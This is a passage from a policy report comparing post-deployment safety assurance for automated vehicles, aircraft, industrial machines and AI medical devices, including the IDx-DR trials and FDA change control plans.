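ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without any fault. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers parts that break and software that malfunctions. But a camera that is working properly can still fail to pick out a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO 21448 calls a circumstance that exposes such a limitation a "triggering condition" (Burton and McDermid, 2023, *Closing the gaps*). Engineers search for triggering conditions, deal with the ones they find by changing the design or restricting where the vehicle drives, and argue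 that the ones they have not found are rare enough. X-ray software with no bugs can likewise miss a nodule hidden behind the heart.

ISO 21448 also covers the operation phase, because an argument about undiscovered conditions can only be provisional. Before release, the maker plans how it will monitor vehicles in the field. If it learns of a new triggering condition, it re-evaluates the risk and, where necessary, updates the software or narrows the operating domain (the conditions in which the system was designed and shown to work).

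Burton and McDermid are concerned that the standard gives no guidance on how to set a numerical limit for the risk from undiscovered conditions, some of which they think will inevitably remain in a complex system. They also point out that a safety argument can lose its validity because society's idea of a tolerable risk has changed, even if the vehicle and the roads have not.

ISO has since issued two documents on automated driving and AI. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles. It calls for an assurance argument for the AI component, which the maker re-evaluates in operation using field data. ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, covers the safety of the automated driving system as a whole, including what the maker does after deployment. Both rank below a full ISO standard, and ISO uses these formats when a field is still developing. All three ISO documents are voluntary. Carmakers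 can write them into supplier contracts and hire assessors to check compliance, in which case the contract sets any penalty for falling short.

### The European Union's rules for driverless vehicles

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets binding EU rules for type approval, in which a national authority assesses a vehicle model before the maker can sell it. The maker must show that the vehicle adds no risk compared with a human driver in similar service. The authority spot-checks the maker's argument and tests the vehicle. Its assessors must be competent in ISO 26262 and the forerunner of ISO 21448, which gives those voluntary standards some legal weight.

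After approval, the maker reports on three timescales:

- **Without delay:** collisions in which someone needs medical assistance, an airbag goes off or the damage exceeds a threshold.
- **Within a month:** certain problems that the maker has to remedy, such as a vehicle that drove outside its operating domain.
- **Every year:** a wider set of events, per hour or per kilometre, with evidence that performance in the field is consistent with the performance assessed before sale.

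The annual report is probably the closest any of these fields comes to a legal requirement of continuous validity. Another clause also comes close. It requires makers that choose their own parameters for the test scenarios, such as how hard a car brakes when another cuts in, to support the assumptions behind those choices with monitoring data.

A maker also needs a certificate for its safety management system, the procedures it uses to manage safety from design to scrapping. The certificate lasts at most three years. The authority may check the system at any time, and must withdraw the certificate if it finds major failures that the maker does not address immediately. The vehicle may then lose its approval.

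An authority would learn very little about a model's safety from deaths alone. The Regulation suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative target, and the EU's scheme for small production runs limits each model to 1,500 registrations a year. At the target rate, 1,500 vehicles each driving 10 hours a day would cause about one death every two years, which is too few to show whether the risk had doubled. The authority can learn more from reports of near misses and of calls to remote operators.

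The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepared the way for automated valet parking in unlimited numbers and requires makers to arrange for any organisation involved in deploying the system to meet the relevant safety-management requirements. However, Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the safety assessment of automated vehicles in use as still conceptual, and notes that periodic roadworthiness inspections were not designed for them.

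### The United Nations rules

Two UN instruments will spread a similar approach more widely. Governments established Global Technical Regulation No. 26 on 24 June 2026. The EU, the United States, China, Japan, Britain and seven other parties voted for it and three abstained, according to the session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a final report on the development of the GTR* (2026). The regulation does not bind makers directly. As NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains, each government should start a process to bring some or all of it into national law, and must notify the UN if it decides that it cannot. (NHTSA is the US road-safety regulator.)

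UN Regulation No. 185 is meant for countries that use type approval and recognise one another's approvals. It is not yet in force and cannot be before late January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July 2026, and it will be adopted six months after that date unless more than a fifth of them object.

Under both instruments, makers must have an audited safety management system and must continuously monitor and report performance (UN News, 2026). They must also submit a safety case. The rules rely on these three elements more than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the March 2026 session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, adds that makers must use what they learn in service to update their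 hazard analysis. Authorities that use type approval can withdraw an approval if a vehicle no longer meets the rules.

An approach with few fixed tests depends on how well somebody examines the safety case. Consumer Reports (2026), the US consumer organisation, welcomed the requirement because it would help keep safety assurances up to date, but warned that without independent evaluation a safety case could become a documentation exercise. That is a particular risk in the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA intervenes later through defect investigations and recalls. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles, but Consumer Reports objects that crash counts mean little unless companies also report the miles driven.

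US requirements may not get much stricter soon. In 2026 NHTSA sought to renew its crash reporting for three years in a streamlined form. It is also updating its guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and on monitoring after deployment. However, the guidance is voluntary, and comments are open until July 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

Governments have already begun to revise the UN rules, and the documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs show what weaknesses they see. Britain found that some requirements had no matching provision for assessing them. The European Commission proposed amendments on safety management and in-service monitoring. Japan raised concerns about end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Investigators may be unable to explain such a system's mistake, and the maker would then struggle to identify which assumption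 in its safety case had failed. The Netherlands suggested regulating AI through the maker's organisational processes, partly to avoid re-approving each model update.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the government unusually wide powers over vehicles already on the road. Much of the Act is not yet in force, and the government aims to implement it fully in the second half of 2027.

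Under the Act, a minister authorises a vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally. A named company, the authorised self-driving entity, is then responsible for ensuring the vehicle continues to meet that test. Companies that run vehicles with nobody in charge on board also need an operator's licence. The government can demand information, order a company to fix problems, fine the company, and vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime.

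The Act also requires the minister to monitor how authorised vehicles perform in general and to publish annual reports. Medical-device law leaves most of this monitoring to manufacturers. A government that must monitor vehicles itself may notice a problem that affects several manufacturers' products, such as trouble with a new type of road marking.

### Aviation

Aviation has the oldest working system for keeping safety evidence valid. An authority, such as the FAA in the United States or EASA in the EU, certifies an aircraft design against detailed airworthiness requirements. Binding rules on continued airworthiness then apply until the aircraft retires:

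- The **designer** supplies maintenance instructions and reports dangerous failures to the authority, within 24 hours in the United States and 72 hours in the EU.
- The **airline** follows an approved maintenance programme and reports defects and incidents. In the EU, each airliner also needs an airworthiness review certificate, which lasts one year. The organisation that manages the aircraft's airworthiness can normally extend it twice, for a year each time, before the aircraft needs another full review of its records and condition.
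- The **authority** can issue an airworthiness directive, which makes it illegal to fly the aircraft without a specified repair, inspection or limit on its use.

A directive applies to every operator at once. Medical regulators can have a device recalled, but they have no routine way to tell each hospital what it must do before switching the device back on.

Airlines must also have a safety management system, under an international standard from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. Much of this system is safety assurance, which means checking whether the measures meant to control each risk still work. In 2024 the FAA extended its own requirement from large airlines to charter operators and to many companies that design and build aircraft. Inspectors from the aviation authority audit these systems, and a company that fails to keep one can lose its licence to operate.

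The Boeing 737 MAX shows both the strength of this arrangement and its limits. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a wrong command from the aircraft's new flight-control software. A crash in Indonesia in October 2018 cast doubt on that assumption, and within days the FAA issued an emergency directive on how crews should respond. That December, the FAA estimated in an internal analysis that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on new software. After a second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, regulators around the world grounded it. The US grounding lasted until November 2020. The reporting system had worked quickly, but the FAA then made another mistaken assumption about pilots, that a written reminder would be enough.

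Rules for machine learning in aircraft are still at an early stage. EASA's guidance, last expanded in 2024, covers systems that assist or team with a human, but not yet more autonomous ones. Under the guidance, applicants should identify the data they will record in service, set target values, thresholds and evaluation periods, and use the results to check whether their design assumptions hold. This is more specific than anything in the FDA's draft on AI devices, but it is also only guidance. EASA began turning it into formal provisions with a proposal in November 2025.

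The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes learned AI, which the designer freezes before service, from learning AI, which changes in operation. The FAA plans to address learned AI first. The roadmap is not binding, so a company seeking to certify a learned component must agree with the FAA, case by case, on how to show that it is safe. Some designers avoid part of this problem by adding runtime assurance to the component. Once the FAA or EASA has certified a component, the ordinary continued-airworthiness duties apply to it.

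### Industrial machines and plants

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It is voluntary, but more specialised standards build on it, and Britain's workplace-safety regulator treats it as a benchmark of good practice.

The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level, or SIL. Among functions that rarely have to act, a SIL 1 function may fail on 1% to 10% of the occasions when it is needed, a SIL 2 function on 0.1% to 1%, and so on up to SIL 4. The probability of failure depends on maintenance. If dangerous failures that the system cannot detect itself occur at a rate λ, and technicians test the function at intervals of *T*, the average probability of failure when needed is roughly λ*T*/2. Suppose a shutdown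 valve has two such failures per million hours. With a test every year (8,760 hours), the probability is about 0.9%, which meets SIL 2. If the plant falls behind and tests the valve every three years, the probability rises to 2.6%, so the SIL 2 claim is no longer true and the valve meets only SIL 1, even though the valve itself has not changed.

IEC 61508 sets requirements for operation, maintenance and modification. The organisation that runs the plant must carry out the required tests and keep records of them. It must also have procedures to check whether failures, and demands on the safety function, are as frequent as the designers assumed. Modifying the system requires authorisation and an analysis of how the change affects safety, followed by a return to the earliest stage of development that the change affects. Assessors must be more independent at higher safety integrity levels (SILs).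 If an inspector finds that a plant has let its protection lapse, general workplace-safety law may allow the inspector to stop the work.

The software clauses of IEC 61508 are hard to apply to machine learning. The standard treats every software fault as systematic, or caused by a mistake in development rather than by random wear. It therefore prescribes development techniques, with stricter ones at higher SILs, instead of measuring how often software fails. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, found that many of these techniques do not apply to machine learning, because developers train a model instead of programming it step by step. They also found that standards bodies could draw up new tables of techniques, but nobody could show that these were as good as the existing ones, because the standard does not measure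 how well those work.

Measured error rates don't meet the SIL 4 requirement either. Adler and Klaes put the usual misclassification rate of such models at between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, while a SIL 4 function may fail between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 of the times it has to act. Models have improved since 2022, but the chest X-ray software in the pooled studies still missed about 2.2% of abnormal images. That rate falls in the SIL 1 range if each abnormal image counts as an occasion when the safety function has to act.

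Adler and Klaes propose replacing fixed tables with assurance cases, another name for safety cases. Their example is an infrared camera that detects workers near a machine. The camera must be able to pick up the workers' body heat through their clothes, and thick new winter jackets could prevent that. In their article for KAN, they suggest building the assurance case into the machine's software, which could then check key assumptions during operation. They also want regulators to specify only the top-level safety claims, because rules about lower-level details may be irrelevant to a particular machine's argument. But regulators would then need people who can judge each argument on its merits, which takes more expertise than checking a table of techniques.

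Under the EU's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, an independent body must assess machine-learning components before sale if they perform safety functions and their behaviour evolves. Machines must also be able to log changes to their safety software, so that an authority can ask for the log later.

EU law requires operators of the most dangerous sites to produce something close to a full safety case. Under the Seveso III Directive of 2012, a company that stores large quantities of dangerous substances must write a safety report for the authorities. It must review the report at least every five years, and sooner after a major accident or when new technical knowledge justifies it. If the company's safety measures are seriously deficient, the authorities must prohibit the site from operating.

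### How medicine compares

The table sets the sectors side by side. None of them leads on every point.

| Sector | Full written safety argument | Duties on operators | What the regulator sees routinely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | No; a risk file and, in the EU, a clinical evaluation | Few; US hospitals report deaths and serious injuries | Mostly reports of harm |
| Automated vehicles, EU and UN | Yes | Limited; most duties fall on the maker | Serious events quickly, wider performance data periodically |
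| Automated vehicles, Britain | Depends on rules still to come | Yes, for licensed operators | Depends on rules still to come |
| Aircraft | No; evidence for each airworthiness requirement | Extensive | Reports of failures and incidents, including many that harmed nobody |
| Industrial machines | Not usually; yes at the most dangerous sites | Extensive | Little beyond accident reports and inspections |

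Part of the difference is technical. A company that builds driverless taxis often runs them too, and its cars send data back over a mobile connection. It can count events per kilometre for the whole fleet, usually with only a few software versions in use. X-ray software may run in a hundred hospitals, each with its own scanners and network. It could automatically report how many images it clears, or how far this month's images differ from last month's. But it cannot report whether it was right, because a missed tumour, unlike a collision, shows up only in a later diagnosis.

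Privacy law makes it harder to link that diagnosis to the image, though less so than people sometimes assume. US health-privacy rules let a hospital share patient data with a device maker for safety surveillance. The EU's data-protection law allows health data to be used to ensure the safety of medical devices, if legislation provides for this with suitable safeguards. Neither requires a hospital to share the data, so its lawyers may reasonably see some risk in sharing and no penalty for refusing.

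Control of the data therefore matters at least as much as privacy. The hospital holds the images, a second hospital may hold the later diagnosis, and a cancer registry may hold the only record that links them. The maker, which has the legal duty to monitor, holds none of this unless its contracts provide for it. Airlines also control their flight data, and in the United States they voluntarily share much of it in pooled, anonymised form. But aviation law directly requires airlines to report certain failures. The EU's vehicle rules instead require the maker to enable the transport operator to give vehicle data to the authorities.

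Medical-device regulators have less power over hospitals than aviation authorities have over airlines. An airline needs its authority's permission to fly passengers. Hospitals answer mainly to other bodies, which assess the overall quality of care and seldom check how particular software performs. The EU's AI Act would require hospitals, as users of high-risk systems, to monitor them according to the provider's instructions and warn the provider of risks. This modest duty does not yet apply to medical devices, and under the Commission's December 2025 proposal it may never do so.

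## The case for a fixed device tested thoroughly before sale

Many device makers would keep safety evidence valid by keeping the device and its use within the conditions originally tested. The maker defines a narrow intended use, runs a strong trial, freezes the software, and relies on complaints and incident reports to reveal problems. Regulators would ask for extra monitoring only where the risk warrants it.

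Makers and trade groups defended this position after the FDA asked in September 2025 how people measure the performance of AI devices in real use. The agency had said that the retrospective tests and static benchmarks behind many such devices are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". Newberger (2025), a device lawyer, cited that passage in the commentary *Request for Comments* as a reason for makers to respond.

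The FDA received more than 100 comments. The trade association AdvaMed wanted the agency to use makers' existing quality systems instead of building new frameworks for AI, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. The endoscope maker Olympus agreed, and said that makers already review device logs and complaints. The Health Innovation Alliance, whose members include patient advocates and healthcare providers, proposed a range of controls, from mandatory post-market studies for high-risk devices to light oversight of administrative software. In contrast, the medical informaticians' association AMIA supports continuous monitoring, according to its *Washington Download* (2025), and patients asked for stronger and more open reporting.

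### Why a locked device might need less monitoring

A locked model does not change with use, so every hospital gets the software that the maker tested. A model that kept learning in each hospital would soon differ from the tested version, and the trial results would no longer apply to it. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association drew this contrast in its comments, saying that locked models may carry lower risk and not require post-market monitoring, while models that update themselves could call for special mechanisms, MedTech Dive reports. AdvaMed states in *Artificial Intelligence in Medtech* (2025) that every AI device the FDA has authorised is locked. Together, the two statements could mean that no AI device then on the US market needed post-market monitoring. China requires makers of self-learning software to lock it after sale and apply again before changing it, according to Zhang,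 Li and colleagues (2025) in *A decade of review in global regulation and research*.

The label then limits the device to the conditions of the trial. It can specify the patients, the equipment and the training that operators need. If a hospital connects an unlisted scanner, the maker's evidence is still correct for the listed scanners, but the hospital is using the device in a way that the evidence does not cover.

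Some changes within those limits will do no harm. The FDA accepts in its draft guidance that drift does not always endanger patients. A broad trial gives a maker grounds to say which changes are harmless. If the chest X-ray software performed equally well on images from eight types of scanner, a hospital that switches from one of those types to another has no obvious reason to worry.

Finally, people tend to notice when a device goes wrong. AdvaMed points out that most AI devices inform clinicians and do not decide on diagnoses or treatment. A radiologist whose software starts marking ribs as tumours will complain within days, and the maker must investigate under the existing quality-system rule. AdvaMed considers these duties sufficient when combined with incident reporting and the FDA's power over recalls. Newberger also objects on legal grounds. She questions what authority the FDA would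 have to impose monitoring on devices that it authorised without it, and argues that duties that apply only to AI devices would require a change in the statute.

### The trial of IDx-DR

The best example of this approach is IDx-DR, which in April 2018 became the first autonomous diagnostic AI the FDA authorised in any field of medicine. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph both eyes. The software then decides whether the patient has more than mild disease and needs to see an eye specialist, and no specialist checks the photographs.

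*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at 10 US primary care clinics between January and July 2017. The software's maker paid for the trial but had no access to the software during the trial. A separate contractor locked the system beforehand, did all the maintenance, and held the images and results until the data were final. The clinic staff who took the photographs had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training.

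For comparison, certified photographers took wider, three-dimensional photographs of the same patients' eyes, along with a scan showing the thickness of the retina. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote, without knowing the software's result.

The trial deliberately excluded people who had already been diagnosed with retinopathy, had had laser treatment, injections or surgery on the retina, or reported persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters. Partway through, the researchers began to seek out people with poorly controlled blood sugar, because they needed more patients with retinopathy to measure sensitivity. They corrected the specificity estimate for this change.

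Of the 900 patients, 819 had usable results from both the software and the readers. The software flagged 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease, including all 16 with the most advanced form, and cleared 556 of the other 621. The main estimates were a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, above targets of 85% and 82.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the 85% target. The formal test was whether sensitivity exceeded 75%. The readers had no complete grading for 40 patients, and if the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

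A sensitivity of 87% means that the software misses about one case in eight. Earlier studies using the same grading scale had found average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% for ophthalmologists examining eyes directly. A nearly identical version of the software had reached 97% on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the lower figure in the clinics to a stricter comparison, novice photographers and less selected patients. A maker that relied on the laboratory figure would have overstated to doctors how many cases the software detects in clinics.

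The FDA turned the conditions of the trial into limits on use. Its decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, restricts the device to adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and to one model of camera, the Topcon NW400. If the software can't give a result, the clinic must retest the patient or refer them to a specialist. The special controls for this new type of device require clinical performance data and operator training, but not a performance monitoring plan. They also require a protocol that defines how large a technical change must be before it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

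The requirement for clinical data applies to competitors too. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective trials of a rival device, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients.

### What later studies of IDx-DR found

In *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice*, Riotto, Gasser and colleagues (2024) checked screening software's results for 1,350 patients at an eye hospital in Lausanne between 2021 and 2023. The software could not grade 209 of them. It found no retinopathy in 795, and two specialists agreed in every case. But it flagged 102 patients as having more than mild disease, and the specialists confirmed only four.

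Those figures are better for the locked device than they look. It wrongly flagged 98 of the roughly 1,137 patients it graded who did not have more than mild disease, which gives a specificity of about 91%, almost the same as in the US trial. The two studies differed in prevalence. Nearly a quarter of the patients in the US trial had more than mild disease, compared with about 1 in 285 in Lausanne, where the screening programme took patients at low risk. The software found all four Lausanne patients with more than mild disease, but four patients are too few to rule out a sensitivity well below the 87% in the trial.

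Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, report that only 63% of 875 inpatients at a German diabetes hospital received a result, compared with 96% in the US trial. The German team did not use drops to widen patients' pupils, did not allow staff to retake images that the software had rejected, and used a second type of camera for some patients. They also included children and people already treated for retinopathy. A defender of the fixed device could fairly say that these patients and methods fell outside the US label. Among patients who did get a result, the software matched the specialist's grade in 54%, overstated the disease in 41% and understated it in 5%.

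Hunfeld and colleagues also tracked a medical student learning to take the photographs. The software rejected 47% of the student's images on the first day and none on the fourth. After a 196-day break during the pandemic, it rejected 19%. The numbers are small, but they show how a clinic's results could get worse after a few months of staff changes, even with the same camera and software.

Results also depend on what researchers count as disease. In a Dutch study described in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 91% under one grading system and 68% under another. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software*, which compares IDx-DR with a competing product, reports that IDx-DR found 141 of the 142 patients who needed referral. But it flagged 332 of all 758 patients, which implies a specificity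 of only about 69%.

The product has also changed since 2018. According to Innolitics, the FDA cleared a new version in 2021 based on software tests and a usability study, with no new clinical data. Another version followed in 2022. A "locked" device therefore stays the same only between releases, and the 2017 trial now serves as evidence for versions it didn't test. This may be reasonable if the changes were small, which the protocol in the special controls is meant to establish.

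When the maker wanted to use a cheaper handheld camera, it ran another trial. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the trial enrolled 626 patients at eight clinics and found a sensitivity of 81.5% and a specificity of 82.2%. The software missed 14 of 60 eyes with sight-threatening disease, mostly because the damage lay outside the smaller area that the camera photographs. The old evidence no longer applied, so the maker measured the difference before selling the software with the new camera, as defenders of the fixed-device approach intend.

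### Few devices have had such a trial

The case for testing before sale depends on the quality of the tests. Zhang and colleagues report that about 43% of AI devices authorised by the FDA lacked clinical validation data, and that only 28% had undergone prospective testing, in which researchers enrol patients first and then see how the device performs. The makers of the remaining 29% or so seem to have tested them only on old images or records. For those devices, the difference between laboratory and clinical performance that appeared in the IDx-DR trial remains unmeasured.

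More than 96% of authorised AI devices came through the 510(k) route, according to the American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025). This route lets a maker rely on similarity to an older product, so a large prospective trial is often unnecessary. Some devices may soon face even less scrutiny. In February, the American College of Radiology (2026) commented on a petition to exempt certain radiology software, including programs that detect disease or prioritise urgent images, from notifying the FDA before sale. Anyone who argues that strong testing before sale justifies lighter monitoring has good reason to oppose such exemptions. The trade groups that oppose new monitoring duties are in practice defending a system in which few devices go through a trial like IDx-DR's.

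### What monitoring costs

To monitor a diagnostic device's accuracy, someone must supply correct diagnoses for recent patients. The American College of Radiology (2025) told the FDA that a busy practice cannot monitor AI without automation, but that automated judgements about the right answer can be wrong, so experts must review the disagreements. It also listed other obstacles: the work of connecting systems, the lack of a common format for AI results and uneven access to patients' later records.

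The American Hospital Association supports monitoring but wants makers to be responsible for it. It says that rural hospitals and others with few resources may lack the staff to do it, and that many have not adopted AI tools as a result. AdvaMed warns that extra reporting could raise costs for patients without protecting them. Both groups have an interest in someone else paying, but the hospitals' account of their own staffing is probably more informative than AdvaMed's warning.

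False alarms add to the burden of monitoring. Suppose a hospital tracks 20 measures of performance every month and investigates whenever one is more than two standard deviations from its usual value. Even if nothing has changed, it should expect about 11 alarms a year. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations reduces this to fewer than one, but a moderate fall in performance can then go unnoticed for longer. Each false alarm takes up a specialist's time, and a cautious hospital may switch off a device that was working well.

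Monitoring devices in use also raises privacy and liability concerns. The American College of Radiology runs a registry that compares AI results with radiologists' reports, and keeps identifiable data at the hospital to protect privacy. This requires infrastructure that a small clinic would have to install and maintain. A maker that collects more performance data creates more records for a patient's lawyer to request, and must decide whether it has to report each dip in performance. Large companies can spread the cost of statisticians, lawyers and data connections over hundreds of customers, but a start-up with five customers needs much the same staff. A universal monitoring rule could therefore protect established firms from competition.

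The strongest objection to monitoring on cost is that it could prevent some patients from being tested. When Abràmoff and colleagues introduced the handheld camera, they calculated that it would find more disease overall than the more sensitive desktop version if it reached at least 1.07 times as many patients. By the same arithmetic, if the desktop version's sensitivity fell unnoticed from 87.2% to 81.5%, the number of people with undetected disease would rise by as much as if sensitivity held steady but the cost of monitoring kept the device from 6.5% of the patients who would otherwise have used it. This assumes that those patients would get no other eye examination, which is plausible for diabetic retinopathy because fewer than half of Americans with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule. It is less plausible for chest X-rays, because a hospital without the software would still send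 the images to a radiologist, though perhaps after a long wait.

### When nobody would notice a failure

The case against extra monitoring is persuasive for software that marks suspicious areas on images a radiologist will read anyway, in a hospital whose equipment and patients seldom change. It is weaker for the software that clears normal chest X-rays without any clinician seeing them, because AdvaMed's reassurance depends partly on clinicians making the decisions.

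Locking the software does not solve this problem. The American College of Radiology told the FDA that performance can shift "even when the underlying model remains the same", because scanners, imaging protocols, patients and users' habits change. The Radiological Society of North America (2025) said that new scanners whose image data the software does not recognise, and temporary staff who use the software wrongly, are "far more common challenges" than drift in the model's inputs or in which answers are correct. This partly supports the makers, since the model itself is seldom the cause. But a wrong result harms patients just as much when the cause is the scanner.

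Whether anyone notices a failure also depends on its type. The German hospital could see that IDx-DR was rejecting many images. In Lausanne, specialists found the false alarms when they examined the patients. Even false alarms may go unreported, though, and a patients' group told the FDA that the usual measures rarely capture extra visits and tests. When a device misses a case, the patient receives only a reassuring result. The next test may catch a missed case of diabetic retinopathy, because doctors advise people without the disease to be tested again a year later, but a patient with a cleared chest X-ray usually has no repeat appointment.

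Some defenders of the risk-based approach accept the distinction. In a letter to the FDA on generative AI, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supported assessing a device by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be, with controls after sale that increase in proportion to both. Software that clears X-rays without human review would rank high on both.

### Checking again at intervals

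Defenders of the fixed device can reply that an autonomous system needs periodic revalidation, not continuous monitoring. The hospital or the maker would run a smaller version of the original test at set times and after any important change. The American Hospital Association suggested that the FDA set requirements for makers according to the device's class, ranging from periodic revalidation to ongoing surveillance.

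The radiologists' comments show how this could work. The American College of Radiology lists events that should prompt retesting, such as new equipment or software that feeds images to the model, a changed imaging protocol, or a new clinic that brings in different patients. Hospitals usually know about these events in advance. The Radiological Society of North America describes reassessment after such changes, together with a human review every year. (It also describes monthly comparisons with other hospitals, so it does not treat revalidation as a complete substitute for monitoring.)

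For the chest X-ray software, a radiologist would re-read a sample of recent images each year and after every change of scanner. The images have to be new because a locked model always gives the same answers to the original test images, so running those again would only confirm that nobody had altered the software.

Revalidation after known changes works well for a new scanner, but less well for gradual changes, such as an ageing population, or changes that nobody reports to the person in charge of testing. Suppose a hospital takes 20,000 chest X-rays a year, 1,000 of them abnormal, and the software's sensitivity falls from 97.8% to 95%. The software would miss 28 more abnormal images a year. If the fall could begin at any time, a yearly check would come six months later on average, after about 14 extra misses. A system that detected the fall within a month would limit them to two or three.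 Both figures assume that the first check after the fall detects it. The hospital would have to weigh about a dozen extra missed abnormalities, some of them minor, against the cost of monitoring all year and the false alarms.

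## The case for agreeing changes in advance and measuring performance in use

Makers keep improving their devices, even those sold as fixed, and hospitals replace their scanners whether or not the maker is ready. Supporters of managed change therefore think the regulator should authorise a plan for changing the device as well as the device itself. The maker and the regulator agree in advance which changes the maker may make, how it will test each one and what result counts as a pass. The maker then measures the device's performance in hospitals, and may keep making changes only while that performance stays acceptable.

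Their main argument is that the usual process delays improvements. A maker that wants to change its device significantly normally has to file a new application, which costs money and takes months. Suppose the maker of the chest X-ray software learns that the software tends to miss nodules behind the heart, and retrains it to find most of them. Hospitals keep using the version that the maker knows is worse until the FDA decides. The maker also has a reason to save up small fixes until they justify an application. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, warns that such delays could keep improvements to surgical AI from patients, because developers refine these systems in many small steps.

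Testing an update can also replace evidence that is out of date. For example, a yearly check may show that the software has become less accurate as a town's population has aged. The maker of a locked device can then narrow the uses listed on its label or apply for permission to fix the problem. A maker with an agreed plan can retrain the software on recent patients, run the agreed tests and release the new version if it passes.

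### What a change control plan contains

US makers can get this kind of advance permission through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which the FDA authorises together with the device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's briefing, dates the first plans to 2020, several years before Congress gave the agency explicit authority for them. RAPS (2024) reported that the FDA finalised its guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024, with a new section on version control. The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August.

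A plan has three parts:

- **Description of modifications.** The maker lists the specific changes it intends to make and how each should affect performance. Suitable changes include retraining to improve accuracy and adding a new source of the same kind of input, such as another manufacturer's scanner.
- **Modification protocol.** The maker describes how it will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate performance and release the update. The pass criteria belong here.
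- **Impact assessment.** The maker compares the device with and without each change, sets out the benefits and risks, and explains how the protocol controls the risks. It also considers how the changes might interact.

Brown and Szewczyk (2025), two lawyers, stress that a plan agreed in advance covers only the changes specified in it. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* adds that the plan is not blanket permission for a device to learn on its own, take on new intended uses or replace its model without restriction. The ordinary rules still apply to any change outside the plan.

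In October 2023 the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's MHRA agreed on five non-binding principles for these plans. A plan should be focused and bounded, so that every change stays within the original intended use. Its design should reflect the risk of each change, and the maker should have evidence that the benefits still outweigh the risks. The maker should be open with users about performance before and after a change. Finally, the plan should be part of how the maker manages the device over its whole life.

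Similarly, the EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system, unless the provider defined and documented the change at the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed that definition must be, and that EU device law has no directly equivalent concept of substantial modification. A maker therefore can't be sure that a European notified body would accept a plan that the FDA has accepted.

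### A new scanner, step by step

Suppose a hospital replaces its X-ray detectors with a model that the software's label does not list. Without a plan, the maker would have to gather evidence for the new detector and perhaps file an application. With a plan, the maker and the FDA would already have settled most of what follows. (The figures are illustrative.)

The plan permits the maker to add detectors for standing chest X-rays of adults by adjusting the step that converts each image into the form the model expects. The model and its threshold stay the same. The plan does not cover a portable machine for patients in intensive care, because those patients are sicker and usually lying down.

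**Test data.** The maker collects 400 abnormal and 2,000 normal images from the new detector, at three or more hospitals, and uses none of them for development. Two radiologists read each image, and a third settles disagreements. A hospital that takes 20,000 chest X-rays a year, 1,000 of them abnormal, would need almost five months to supply 400 abnormal images alone, so pooling hospitals is much faster. Until the test is finished, radiologists report every image from the new detector while the software runs in the background.

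**Pass criteria.** The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity must be above 95%. If the software misses nine of the 400 abnormal images, its estimated sensitivity is 97.8% and the lower end is about 95.8%, so it meets this criterion. It can miss at most 11 and still do so. The plan also sets a minimum specificity, and separate minimums for urgent findings such as a collapsed lung. Without the minimums for urgent findings, a detector that blurred the edge of the lung could cause the software to miss collapsed lungs and still pass because the software detected other diseases well.

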